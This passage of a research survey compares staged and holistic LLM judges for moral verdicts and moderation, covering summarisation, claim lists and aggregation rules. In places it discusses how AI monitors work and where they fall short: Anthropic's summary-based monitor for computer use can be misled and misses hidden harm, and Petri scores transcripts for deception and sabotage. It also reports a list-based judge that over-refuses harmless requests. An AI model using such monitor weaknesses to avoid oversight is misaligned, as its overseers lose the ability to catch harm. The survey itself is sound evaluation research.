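The summariser also adds a source of noise. In a summary-only design, the probability of a verdict $y$ on a text $x$ is an average over the summaries $s$ that the model might write:

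$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid s).$$

Suppose the summariser includes the promise in 80% of runs, and the judge blames the narrator 95% of the time when the summary mentions the promise and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Two complete runs would then disagree about blaming the narrator 35% of the time. If a researcher saved one summary and reran only the judge, the disagreement would be just 9.5%, so measuring the noise floor fairly requires rerunning the summariser too.

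A restatement can change the verdict even when it keeps every fact, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's third-person retellings suggest. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of grammar by using 27 variants of each of 550 sentences, which differ only in features such as person, number and gender. At one extreme, the best-performing model was 19.6% more likely to call a sentence fair when it was about one non-binary person in the third person. The invoice text never gives the narrator's gender, so the choice of "he", "she" or "they" to replace "I" in a summary can affect the verdict, though an effect found in single sentences may be weaker in a longer story.

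In content moderation, a post may break a rule because of its tone, so restating an insult neutrally can turn it into a complaint. Spelling out what a post implies has the opposite effect and makes the post look more like a violation. Such a summary may in effect already contain a verdict, much like the premises that Su and colleagues supplied.

Some researchers also restate texts to keep models from recalling answers they saw in training. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) tested models that had probably seen many r/AmItheAsshole posts and their verdicts. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without the forum's language and structure, then asked it three times whether the retelling seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never flagged. Restating evidently does not hide a text's origin very well, although GPT-4o-mini may also have flagged some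 retellings just because they described an everyday quarrel. The human verdicts still came from people who had read the original posts, so if a retelling left out a decisive fact, the model and the human readers judged different cases.

### Rewriting a prompt to remove opinion

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, compared the two designs directly on trivia questions. The questions included an unsure comment from the user that suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or doubted the right one. In one example, the user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and guessed Johnny Depp. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, agreed and made up details of Depp's time in the band.

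In this method, the same model first extracted the parts of the prompt that were not the user's opinion. A second call gave it only this extract and an instruction to answer in an unbiased way. The model now correctly named Keanu Reeves on the Dogstar question.

| What the model saw | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's comment | 62.8 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7 |
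| Original and rewritten text together | 74.5 |
| Rewritten text alone | 80.3 |
| Question to which no comment had been added | 82.0 |

Keeping the original in view lowered the score by 5.8 points, even though the prompt labelled it as possibly biased and instructed the model to answer from the rewritten version. The test used 200 questions, and the percentages are consistent with 600 answers, one for each question with each kind of comment. With 600 answers, the gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning instead of rewriting did not help.

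The rewriting also removed useful hints. The model did better with a comment that suggested the right answer than with no comment, and rewriting took that advantage away. A summariser could cause a similar loss with a moral text by removing the narrator's opinion of the other person when that opinion is a clue to how the narrator behaved.

Rewriting also helped with maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, raising accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences brought no consistent improvement.

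In a third task, which is closer to judging, the model commented on an argument after the user said, for instance, that they liked it or had written it. GPT-4 scored the comments for neutrality out of 5. They averaged 2.23 with the user's remark, 3.0 without it and 3.82 with the rewritten prompt. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that rewriting made the comments more neutral than removing the remark did because it also toned down the argument. Toning it down may be harmless in a discussion, but a moderator would be judging a milder post than the one the user wrote.

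These results come from one model that is now three years old. The experimenters had also inserted the irrelevant material themselves, so removing it did little harm except when the hint was right. In a quarrel, people often disagree about which details are relevant, so leaving some out of a summary decides part of the case before it is judged. The 5.8-point advantage of using the rewritten text alone therefore applies when the rewrite omits little useful information, and it could shrink or reverse on moral texts.

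### Keeping moral wording in a news summary

Summarisers lose morally important wording. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) discusses a news story in which environmental groups said they were "terribly dismayed" by a US climate plan. A summary that reports only that the groups criticised the plan is correct but much weaker.

The study used 400 news articles in which human annotators had labelled each word describing an event or action as morally charged or neutral. About 21% of these words, or 24 per article, were morally charged. Three language models then summarised 60 of the articles in up to 200 words each, using five kinds of prompt. One asked only for a summary, and another asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing. The other three also supplied a list of morally charged words to keep, which came from the summarising model,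 from a smaller model trained on the human annotations, or directly from the annotations.

The automatic measure counted how many of the marked words survived. Crowd workers highlighted passages that they considered morally framed and rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. Eight media and communication experts gave each summary an overall rating on the same scale, for 24 of the articles. These are the results for Llama-3-70B, the only model whose summaries people rated:

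| Prompt | Moral words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Preserve the moral framing | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Model's own word list | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Trained model's word list | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Human word list | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

The crowd saw only a small improvement. Liscio and colleagues report that the last two prompts were significantly better than the other three, but they made ten comparisons between prompts. A strict correction for that would lower the significance threshold to 0.005, and the smallest p-value was 0.006. The experts preferred every other prompt to the plain one, and this result is better supported because three of those four differences pass the stricter threshold.

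Keeping more moral words did not reliably make a summary better. The human list preserved the most moral words but did not get the highest rating from either group, and the word counts did not correlate significantly with the crowd's ratings. Automatic measures of general quality were similar for all the prompts, although asking only to preserve the moral framing lowered them slightly. A pipeline that checked its summaries with these measures could miss a serious loss of moral content.

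The experts also noticed moral language that the summariser had added to neutral passages. This accounted for 23.4% of their comments on summaries written from the model's own word list, compared with 2.6% for plain summaries and 2.4% for summaries written from the trained model's list. These percentages are based on small counts, but the finding matters because a judge that sees only the summary would treat the summariser's opinion as part of the case.

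Quotations may help with both problems because they keep the original wording and show whose words they are. The articles averaged 4.27 quoted passages. Plain summaries kept about one, while summaries written from the model's own word list contained nearly four.

Liscio and colleagues rated the summaries but did not ask for verdicts based on them, so their results don't show whether preserving the wording better would bring verdicts based only on a summary closer to those based on the full text. Their aim also differs from a judge's, because a news summary should keep the journalist's framing, while a moral judge might want to remove the narrator's framing and keep the facts. The two are hard to separate in the invoice text, where "promised" is both a morally charged word and the fact on which the verdict depends.

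### Summaries that make long records readable

A more practical reason to summarise a text is its length. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) notes that almost all tests of language models as detectors of harmful content have used single sentences, so long threads and conversations remain largely unexplored. Platforms and AI companies still have to monitor such material.

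Anthropic began summarising long records to monitor computer use, a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer for a user. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the system in February 2025. It has four steps:

1. A model reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted and what happened.
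2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, citing representative interactions.
3. The summarising prompt also defines levels of harm, so the model assigns a level as well as writing a summary. It can do this for a single interaction or for the overall pattern.
4. A human reviewer reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

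The model reads the full text when it assigns a harm level to a single interaction, but only summaries when it assigns one to a user's overall pattern. The human reviewer can see both the full text and the summaries.

This arrangement can detect harms that no single interaction would reveal. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and it takes many such requests to show which is more likely. Sumers and colleagues also report that the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not explicitly mention.

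Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. Including summaries with minor faults, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful. The sample mixed real use with the company's own attempts to misuse the system, so the rates for harmful interactions alone could be lower, especially if a user is trying to hide the harm. Anthropic withholds the summarising prompt because an attacker could use it to mislead the summariser.

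Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the harm levels against the reviewers' decisions but did not publish the results. They also did not report a comparison with a judge that read the full interactions. Reviewers open the originals only after a report has raised suspicion, so their check works better for false alarms than for missed harm. Anthropic also runs ordinary classifiers, which may catch some of the cases that the summaries miss.

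### Quotations first in the Petri judge

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, puts a second through simulated scenarios. A third model, the judge, then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on many dimensions, such as deceiving the user or flattering them unprompted. The current version has 38 dimensions, according to the *Inspect Petri* documentation from Meridian Labs, which now develops the tool with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

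Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the Petri judge reads the whole transcript, with every message numbered. The judge first quotes the important moments, then uses the quotations to write a summary and justify its scores. The summary therefore does not replace the transcript, and a reader can check each quotation against the numbered message.

Anthropic reports that the judge's explanations are more accurate and useful, with far fewer invented details, when it quotes the text before summarising it than when it summarises directly. But it describes the improvement only qualitatively, without error rates for either order. The claim also covers only the explanations, so the scores could be just as good without the quotations.

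When the judge writes its scores also matters, because a score written before the quotations is a direct verdict. Anthropic's account puts the quotations before the summary and justifications but doesn't mention where the scores come. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* lists all four outputs without giving their order. However, it states that the judge justifies only scores above 1, which suggests that the judge has at least provisional scores by the time it writes the justifications.

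The quotation step would be fairly easy to test, because Petri can rescore an existing transcript without repeating the conversation. The test would need many transcripts or repeated runs, because in Anthropic's preliminary experiments, two sets of scores from the same judge on the same transcripts correlated at only about 0.75 to 0.85.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a controlled test of the complete sequence, in which a model summarises a text, lists the items that matter and then judges the text again. It also seems that no one has repeated Weston and Sukhbaatar's comparison of the two designs on moral or moderation verdicts. The relevant work is spread over several fields, so such tests may exist without being widely known.

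A useful experiment would have the same judge give verdicts on the original alone, the summary alone and both together. A fourth condition would pair the original with a second copy of itself, since a longer prompt and a second reading might change some verdicts even without a summary. To test the full sequence of stages, researchers would also need to leave out one stage at a time. If people marked the decisive facts in each text beforehand, researchers could check how many verdicts changed because the summariser had dropped one of those facts.

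## Listing the claims, features or violations in a text

A list breaks a text into items that a judge can mark one at a time, such as claims the text makes, facts that bear on blame, or rules the text might break. Like a summary, a list can leave out the fact that decides the case. But it shows which points the judge considered, and a reader can check one mark without redoing the whole judgement.

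### Who chooses the items

The designer can write one set of questions to use on every text, as HateGuard does with its five questions about hate speech, or take one item from each rule in a policy. The model can also write a new list for each text. Fixed questions make verdicts easier to compare and can cover things a text doesn't mention, but they miss anything their author didn't foresee. A list written by the model can fit an unusual case, but it may differ from run to run, which can change the verdict.

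The model then marks each item, in one reply or in separate calls. A mark might be yes or no, for or against the narrator, or "does not apply".

A list can be faulty before the model has marked anything. These invented examples use the invoice text about Joanne's billing error.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The list never mentions the promise. |
| Invention | "The narrator wanted to get Joanne into trouble." |
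| Overlap | "Broke a promise" and "betrayed a colleague's trust" count as two marks against the narrator. |
| Lost context | "Told the manager who made the mistake" appears without the manager's question. |
| Too little splitting | "Broke a promise to answer the manager honestly" gets one mark for both a fault and an excuse. |

### Splitting errors in fact-checking

Most measurements of these faults come from fact-checking, where many systems break a statement into short claims and check each against evidence. In 30 examples from *WiCE* (2023), model-made lists left out an intermediate clause in 16.7% of cases and split the statement too far in 13.3%. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT's lists with human ones and found that the number of claims differed for 66 of 277 sentences, with ChatGPT listing more in 48 of those.

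The most recent check had better results. In *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, 11 of 120 lists had faults. Five changed the meaning slightly, three split the text too little, two left a pronoun or similar reference unexplained, and one contained an uninformative claim. The researchers found no omitted or invented claims, and correcting the faulty lists hardly changed the scores.

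A factual answer states nearly everything worth listing, while a hostile post or a one-sided story leaves more of it implied. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, points out that splitting a statement can preserve its truth but lose what a reader would infer from it. The earlier example of soft hate claims that a certain group increases crime. A judge could list everything that post states and find no call to expel anyone, because the post leaves that conclusion to the reader.

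Even good lists don't reliably improve factual verdicts. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some studies found that splitting a text helped and others that it hurt. *CREDENCE* (2026) names ProgramFC and SAFE as systems in which it helped, and cites Hu and colleagues on the harm very fine splitting can do. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised fact-checkers, at two to four times the cost.

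Part of the disagreement may come from the evidence supplied with each claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a statement into smaller claims helped only when each claim came with evidence selected for it. Supplying every claim with the evidence for the whole statement brought no improvement on two of the test sets.

The best item size also varies by checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some checkers perform better on claims of a different size from those a standard splitting method produces. If items are too large, a checker may accept a statement with several parts on evidence for only one, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes as a recurrent error. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that the score for the same text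 can change with the splitting method, so a platform that compares posts by their item scores should split them all the same way.

### Listing from the answer or from the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared lists with a holistic judgement under controlled conditions. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. Zhang wrote four prompts, each for a single call:

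- **Holistic rubric:** assess correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without splitting the answer into claims.
- **Answer's claims:** list the claims in the candidate answer and check each against the reference.
- **Reference's claims:** list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each.
- **Both lists:** do both of these checks.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two candidate answers. One was an exact copy of the reference and counted as supported. For TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, the other was a wrong answer and counted as unsupported. ASQA's questions can be read in several ways, and QAMPARI's have many correct answers. For these two datasets, Zhang built the other candidate from the first half of the dataset's answers and counted it as partially supported, even if everything in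 it was true.

These are the accuracies in percent. Zhang ran Sonnet 4.6 with only two of the prompts.

| Dataset | Prompt | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Holistic rubric | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.75 | 81.0 |
| | Answer's claims | 77.75 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| | Reference's claims | 97.5 | 93.25 | 86.75 | – |
| | Both lists | 90.0 | 80.25 | 75.5 | – |
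| QAMPARI | Holistic rubric | 99.25 | 99.75 | 99.25 | 99.5 |
| | Answer's claims | 97.5 | 92.75 | 95.25 | 96.25 |
| | Reference's claims | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.75 | – |
| | Both lists | 98.25 | 98.75 | 99.25 | – |
| TruthfulQA | Holistic rubric | 97.0 | 96.75 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| | Answer's claims | 97.5 | 97.75 | 96.25 | 97.5 |
| | Reference's claims | 98.5 | 97.25 | 95.5 | – |
| | Both lists | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.75 | – |

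On ASQA, judges were 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate when they listed the answer's claims than when they used the holistic rubric, and 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate when they listed the reference's claims. GPT-4.1 scored only 56.5% when it listed the answer's claims, while a judge that always answered "supported" would have scored 50%. It recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 46.5% under the holistic rubric and 87% when it listed the reference's claims.

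One ASQA question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference answer is 28 July 1923, with a note that work on the arch began in October 1928. The candidate answer includes only the 1923 date. When Opus 4.6 listed the candidate's claims, it found one, confirmed it and answered "supported". Such a list cannot show that the arch is missing. With a list of the reference's claims, which includes the arch, Opus 4.6 answered "partially supported".

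Wrong answers in TruthfulQA contain a false claim, which a list of the answer's claims can expose. On TruthfulQA, judges were 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate when they used this list than when they used the holistic rubric. The difference is clear for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, but for each of the other two judges it depends on only four questions.

Listing the reference's claims has the opposite weakness. The judge checks only whether those claims are present, so an answer that includes them all and adds a falsehood is likely to pass. Zhang's main test contained no such answers, so this weakness could not have lowered the scores. Listing the claims in both the answer and the reference catches both faults in principle. On ASQA, however, it was less accurate than listing the reference's claims alone, and it used 71% to 74% more tokens than the holistic rubric, compared with 28% to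 29% more for the reference's claims alone. On QAMPARI, listing the reference's claims alone used 63% to 69% more tokens than the rubric with no meaningful gain in accuracy.

### Lists that came after the verdict

Zhang's experiment is weaker evidence about listing as a stage, because every prompt told the model to put its verdict in the first field of the reply, before the claims. Between 19% and 33% of replies, depending on the prompt, had other text around the requested fields, so some judges may have reasoned before giving a verdict, but Zhang doesn't report how often.

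The differences in accuracy probably come largely from what each prompt told the model to look for. A small check on 50 ASQA answers supports this. In it, Zhang kept the holistic instructions, including the one not to split the answer into claims, but requested the fields used for listing its claims.

| Correct out of 50 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic instructions and fields | 44 | 36 |
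| Holistic instructions, claim-list fields | 40 | 31 |
| Claim-list instructions and fields | 39 | 29 |

Changing only the requested fields removed most of the holistic rubric's advantage, although gaps of four or five answers are uncertain. The holistic fields explicitly include missing points, which may have reminded the judge to look for them.

Zhang also tried telling the judge to list the claims, check them and then decide. Opus 4.6 did no better with this prompt on the same kind of ASQA test, but the prompt also requested the verdict field first. Moving that field to the end would show whether writing the list helps.

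### A looser standard reverses the ranking

An answer can be correct without being complete, so Zhang relabelled 60 candidates for factual correctness. Nine labels changed, all for incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang now considered supported. One of these answers gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but not the date Congress passed it.

The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were right under the original labels and then under the new ones.

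| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's claims | 53 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 48 → 55 |
| Holistic rubric | 55 → 52 | 50 → 53 | 50 → 53 |
| Reference's claims | 59 → 50 | 56 → 51 | 55 → 52 |

The new labels reversed the ranking of the prompts for every judge, although no verdict had changed. When Opus 4.6 listed the reference's claims, it marked all nine disputed answers as incomplete, which was right under the original labels and wrong under the new ones. Listing the answer's claims and using the holistic rubric gave totals only one or two answers apart. One person wrote the new labels, possibly after seeing the judges' replies. The sample is too small to show which prompt people would generally prefer, but the reversal shows that which list works best depends on what the label means.

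### What applies to moral and content verdicts

Zhang's labels are factual, so applying the results to blame or hate speech involves some conjecture. The safest result to apply is that listing what a text contains can miss what it leaves out. For example, the invoice text doesn't say whether the narrator warned Joanne before speaking to the manager. A list of the facts in the text wouldn't reveal this omission, but a fixed question such as "Did the narrator warn her?" would.

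In content moderation, the written policy could replace the reference. A judge that checks the rules one by one might avoid a problem seen in the GMP benchmark, where models in thinking mode often named some violations and missed others. But Zhang's large gains on ASQA don't indicate how much a list of rules would help a moderator. Those gains came from noticing what an answer lacked, and a good answer should cover everything in the reference, whereas most posts break few rules or none.

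### Fixed questions about breaking a rule

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested a fixed list that came before the verdict. They gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, 148 short cases in which someone might break a rule. The rules forbade jumping a queue, interfering with someone else's property, or cannonballing into a camp swimming pool. In one case, a cleaner wants to go ahead of five people waiting for a bathroom.

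Their method, MoralCoT, puts these questions to the model in sequence and includes its earlier answers in each new prompt:

1. Does the action break a rule?
2. What is the purpose of the rule?
3. Who will be worse off, and by how much?
4. Who will be better off, and by how much?
5. Do the benefits of breaking the rule outweigh the costs?
6. Taking all this into account, is the action acceptable?

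The reference label was the majority view of participants in the United States. MoralCoT scored 64.5 on an F1 measure weighted by the number of cases with each label, 6.2 points above Delphi++, a model trained on ethical judgements, and 10.5 above InstructGPT when asked directly. But accuracy rose only from 64.4% for InstructGPT to 66.1% for MoralCoT, a difference of two to three cases.

The published error rates explain the difference. They imply roughly these numbers, averaged over four wordings of the prompt:

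| Cases in which the model allowed the action | Asked directly | With MoralCoT |
|---|---|---|
| 58 exceptions that most people accepted | 6 | 24 |
| 90 exceptions that most people rejected | 1 | 17 |

At least 34 verdicts must have flipped, about 18 from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. The questions reversed about 35% of the model's wrong refusals and 18% of its correct ones, so they did more than make it lenient at random. But most of the F1 gain came from balancing the two kinds of error better.

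F1 also improved unevenly, from 42.4 to 62.1 on the queue cases but only from 70.0 to 70.7 on the property cases. MoralCoT's probabilities didn't get closer to the share of people who would allow each action, and on one of the two measures they were much further away. Chain-of-thought reasoning had a similar effect in Wang and colleagues' study, where it made the model's probabilities more extreme.

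Many of InstructGPT's answers to the individual questions were wrong. Its accuracy was 54% on losses, 50% on benefits and 40% on the purpose of the rule, where random answers scored 37%. The answers may therefore have contributed less than the questions themselves, which suggest that a rule can have exceptions. Asking the final question with answers taken from unrelated cases would help separate the two effects.

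When Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT for a direct verdict followed by an explanation, it also left out 38.5% of the people or groups affected, such as those further back in a queue. Asking who would be worse off is an obvious remedy, although the model still has to identify everyone affected. InstructGPT is long obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Finding the morally relevant facts

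MoralCoT's questions specify what the model should look for. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models could find the morally relevant facts by themselves. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, listed the relevant features of a case, divided 100 points among them by importance and explained why each mattered. The models then gave an overall judgement and named any further information that would be useful.

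Members of the public answered the same questions. On 12 published cases, four of the six models were significantly better than the public at identifying the relevant features. About 590 other people compared pairs of answers without a reference list. Raters would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one in an estimated 58% of comparisons, and Claude's in 53%.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant detail. Three models now did significantly worse than the public, and the estimated preference for Claude fell to 41%. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

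The human answers had an advantage because the researchers chose the best of several human replies to each case but used each model's first reply. This was true in both experiments, so it doesn't by itself explain why the models did worse in the second. But the writers and raters also changed between experiments, and each experiment used only 12 cases. The drop therefore only suggests that irrelevant detail caused the difficulty. All six models are also now old.

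Despite the weaker lists, no model in the second experiment differed significantly from the public in how well it combined its reasons into a clear judgement. The verdicts may still have been affected, because a clear judgement can rest on an incomplete list.

Four of the same researchers reached a more optimistic result in a larger test of newer models, reported in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 short moral cases, then added noise that shouldn't matter morally, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features with and without the noise.

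The test measured stability, so it needed no list of correct features. For each version of a case, the researchers combined the features from three replies. A separate model turned each feature into numbers representing its meaning. The researchers then matched each feature with the most similar one from the other version and averaged the similarities.

The noise significantly changed the number of features listed for most combinations of model and noise type. Average similarity still ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues conclude that noise mainly affected how finely the models divided the same moral content.

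The averages could still hide an important omission. Suppose nine of a list's ten features have matches in the other list with a similarity of 0.86. If the tenth is missing from the other list and its closest match scores 0.61, the average is still 0.835. In the invoice text, that tenth feature could be the promise. Combining three replies also hides omissions that a judge working from a single list would make.

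The comparison with unrelated cases shows how low the similarity could fall, but the researchers don't report how similar a model's lists would be if it read the same clean case twice. Without that baseline, it's unclear whether 0.86 reflects any loss. They could estimate the baseline from the three replies they already have for each clean case. They also acknowledge that a model would appear perfectly stable if it produced the same generic list for every case.

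The two studies' results are compatible. In the earlier study, people judged whose list was better. The later one measured how much a model's list changed, and it used newer models at high reasoning effort. Neither study collected verdicts made without a list, so they don't show whether listing the features changes or improves the verdict.

### Questions based on a judge's own mistakes

Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, did compare itemised verdicts with holistic ones, for the task of choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The method combines model-made and fixed items, because the judge writes the questions once and then uses the same collection for every new pair. First, the judge makes a holistic choice on 1,985 pairs from RewardBench, and the researchers collect its mistakes. Five stages follow:

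1. **Sketch:** the judge turns its mistakes into conditional questions. An invented example is "If the request is dangerous, which reply refuses more clearly: A, B or not applicable?"
2. **Expand:** a program groups the questions into 25 clusters by meaning.
3. **Sort:** it orders the questions in each cluster so that the first few are as different as possible.
4. **Summarize:** a model writes one general condition for each cluster and merges near-duplicates.
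5. **Evaluate:** the judge selects the clusters that apply to a new pair and answers up to ten questions from each. The reply with more votes wins.

The comparison used 1,000 other pairs from RewardBench. The holistic judge wrote a chain of thought and then made one choice. Lee and colleagues excluded pairs with tied SESSE votes from SESSE's accuracy. The first two accuracy columns are percentages of the remaining pairs.

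| Judge | Holistic | SESSE | Ties | Holistic accuracy on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8 | 66.3 | 21.3 | 66.7 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0 | 82.0 | 2.6 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5 | 93.3 | 3.5 | 69.5 |

SESSE was less accurate with all three judges, significantly so with the first two. Leaving out ties favours SESSE, because a holistic judge has to answer those pairs too. If a tie counts as half correct, as in Wang and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, the gap for Qwen2-VL-7B widens from 3.5 to 6.3 points.

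Lee and colleagues describe the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash as near-parity and point out that SESSE matched a judge trained for the task, which scored 92.7%. But Gemini's holistic score was already higher than that, so the match doesn't show that the list helped. With ten questions per cluster, SESSE needs about 282 model calls per pair, compared with one for the holistic judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with only two questions per cluster, which would still require many calls.

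The main benefit is the record of votes. The two Gemini judges' votes rarely tied, but their holistic accuracy was much lower on the pairs where they did. A platform could send tied pairs to a person. The record can also show which question led to a mistake, though the questions may overlap. For Qwen2-VL-7B, one general condition covered 51.9% of the pairs, and accuracy fell when the judge answered more than three questions per cluster. Lee and colleagues attribute the decline to redundant questions.

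Better questions alone didn't make that judge more accurate. When Qwen2-VL-7B used questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, its best score was again 66.3%. Its ability to answer the questions seems to have limited its accuracy.

The safety results are the closest to content moderation. On questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, SESSE raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. On harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, accuracy fell by 27.1% relative to holistic judging. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the step that selects clusters, which applied safety questions to harmless requests.

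We would expect both changes if the list made the judge favour refusals. GPT-3.5 showed a similar shift when it reasoned about posts, catching more offensive ones but also flagging more harmless ones. A moderator that works through a list of violations could do the same, because each item prompts it to look for a problem.

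## Combining item judgements into one verdict

Combining item judgements into one verdict requires an aggregation rule. Changing the rule can flip the verdict even if every item judgement stays the same, so some flips between direct and staged verdicts may come from the rule rather than from anything the model detected in the text.

### The same marks under different rules

Let $x_i = 1$ if the judge answers yes to item $i$ and 0 if it answers no, with $n$ items in all. The verdict $V$ is 1 for a violation (or for blame) and 0 otherwise.

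| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Any violation | $V = \max_i x_i$ |
| All conditions met | $V = \min_i x_i$ |
| Weighted sum with a threshold | $V = 1$ if $\sum_i w_i x_i \ge t$, otherwise 0 |
| Final holistic verdict | the model reads the text and the marks, then draws $V$ from $P(V \mid \text{text}, x_1, \dots, x_n)$ |

The first two rules are extreme cases of the weighted sum. If every weight is 1, a threshold of $t = 1$ flags a text if any item is marked, and a threshold of $t = n$ flags it only if all $n$ items are marked. The final holistic verdict has no fixed weights, so the model can weigh the same item differently from one text to the next, or ignore the list.

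Suppose the judge of the invoice text counts the broken promise against the narrator, and counts the manager's direct question and the client's faulty account in the narrator's favour.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At fault if any mark is against the narrator | At fault |
| At fault only if all marks are against the narrator | Not at fault |
| At fault if most marks are against the narrator | Not at fault |
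| The promise counts 3 and the other items 1 each | At fault, by 3 to 2 |

Applying different rules to the same saved marks is a cheap way to find out how many flips come from the rule alone.

### How item errors add up

Suppose a moderator checks each post against ten rules, and each check wrongly reports a violation in 3% of harmless posts. If the errors are independent, the any-violation rule flags

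$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{10} = 26\%$$

of harmless posts. To keep the total at 3%, each check could have a false-alarm rate of only 0.3%.

The all-conditions rule has the opposite problem. If a text must meet ten conditions and the judge independently recognises each one 95% of the time, it passes only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the texts that meet them all. To pass 95% of those texts, the judge would have to recognise each condition 99.5% of the time.

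False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts break exactly one rule each and that the relevant check catches 80% of those violations. The any-violation rule would correctly flag about 42 of the 50 posts and wrongly flag about 249 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about one in seven flagged posts would break a rule. A few of the 42 would be flagged only because another check marked them by mistake after the relevant check missed the violation.

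Requiring a second mark removes most false alarms but also most of the correct flags:

| Marks needed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts with one violation flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 26% | 85% |
| 2 of 10 | 3.5% | 20% |

A threshold of two suits items that tend to appear together, such as several signs of one harassment campaign, but not a list of separate rules, because a post that breaks only one rule would fall below the threshold.

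Errors are rarely independent, so the combined error rate depends on how much they overlap. If ten checks each wrongly flag 3% of harmless posts, together they flag 3% when they all flag the same posts and 30% when no two flag the same post. If a verdict requires ten conditions and each is recognised 95% of the time, all ten are recognised in 95% of cases when the misses fall on the same cases, and in 50% when no two misses do.

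A case between these limits is more realistic. Suppose one harmless post in ten is provocative, perhaps because it quotes a slur to condemn it, and each check has a 21% false-alarm rate on such posts and 1% on the rest. The average false-alarm rate is still 3%, but the any-violation rule now flags 18% of harmless posts instead of 26%, including 91% of the provocative ones. Correlation between the checks therefore reduces the total number of harmless posts flagged but concentrates the errors on people who discuss sensitive subjects.

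For a sum or an average, correlation does more harm than good. With item errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between each pair, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If each item judgement has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of ten independent judgements has variance $0.1\sigma^2$. If each pair of judgements has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is $0.37\sigma^2$. Marking all the items in one reply probably increases the correlation.

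### A majority for each condition but not for the verdict

Sampling several judgements and taking a majority is a common way to reduce noise, but with more than one condition there are two ways to count. Suppose a forum bans posts that identify a person and accuse that person of misconduct. In the invoice text, it is debatable whether a first name identifies Joanne and whether a billing error is misconduct. Three runs might answer as follows:

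| Run | Identifies a person? | Alleges misconduct? | Breaks the rule? |
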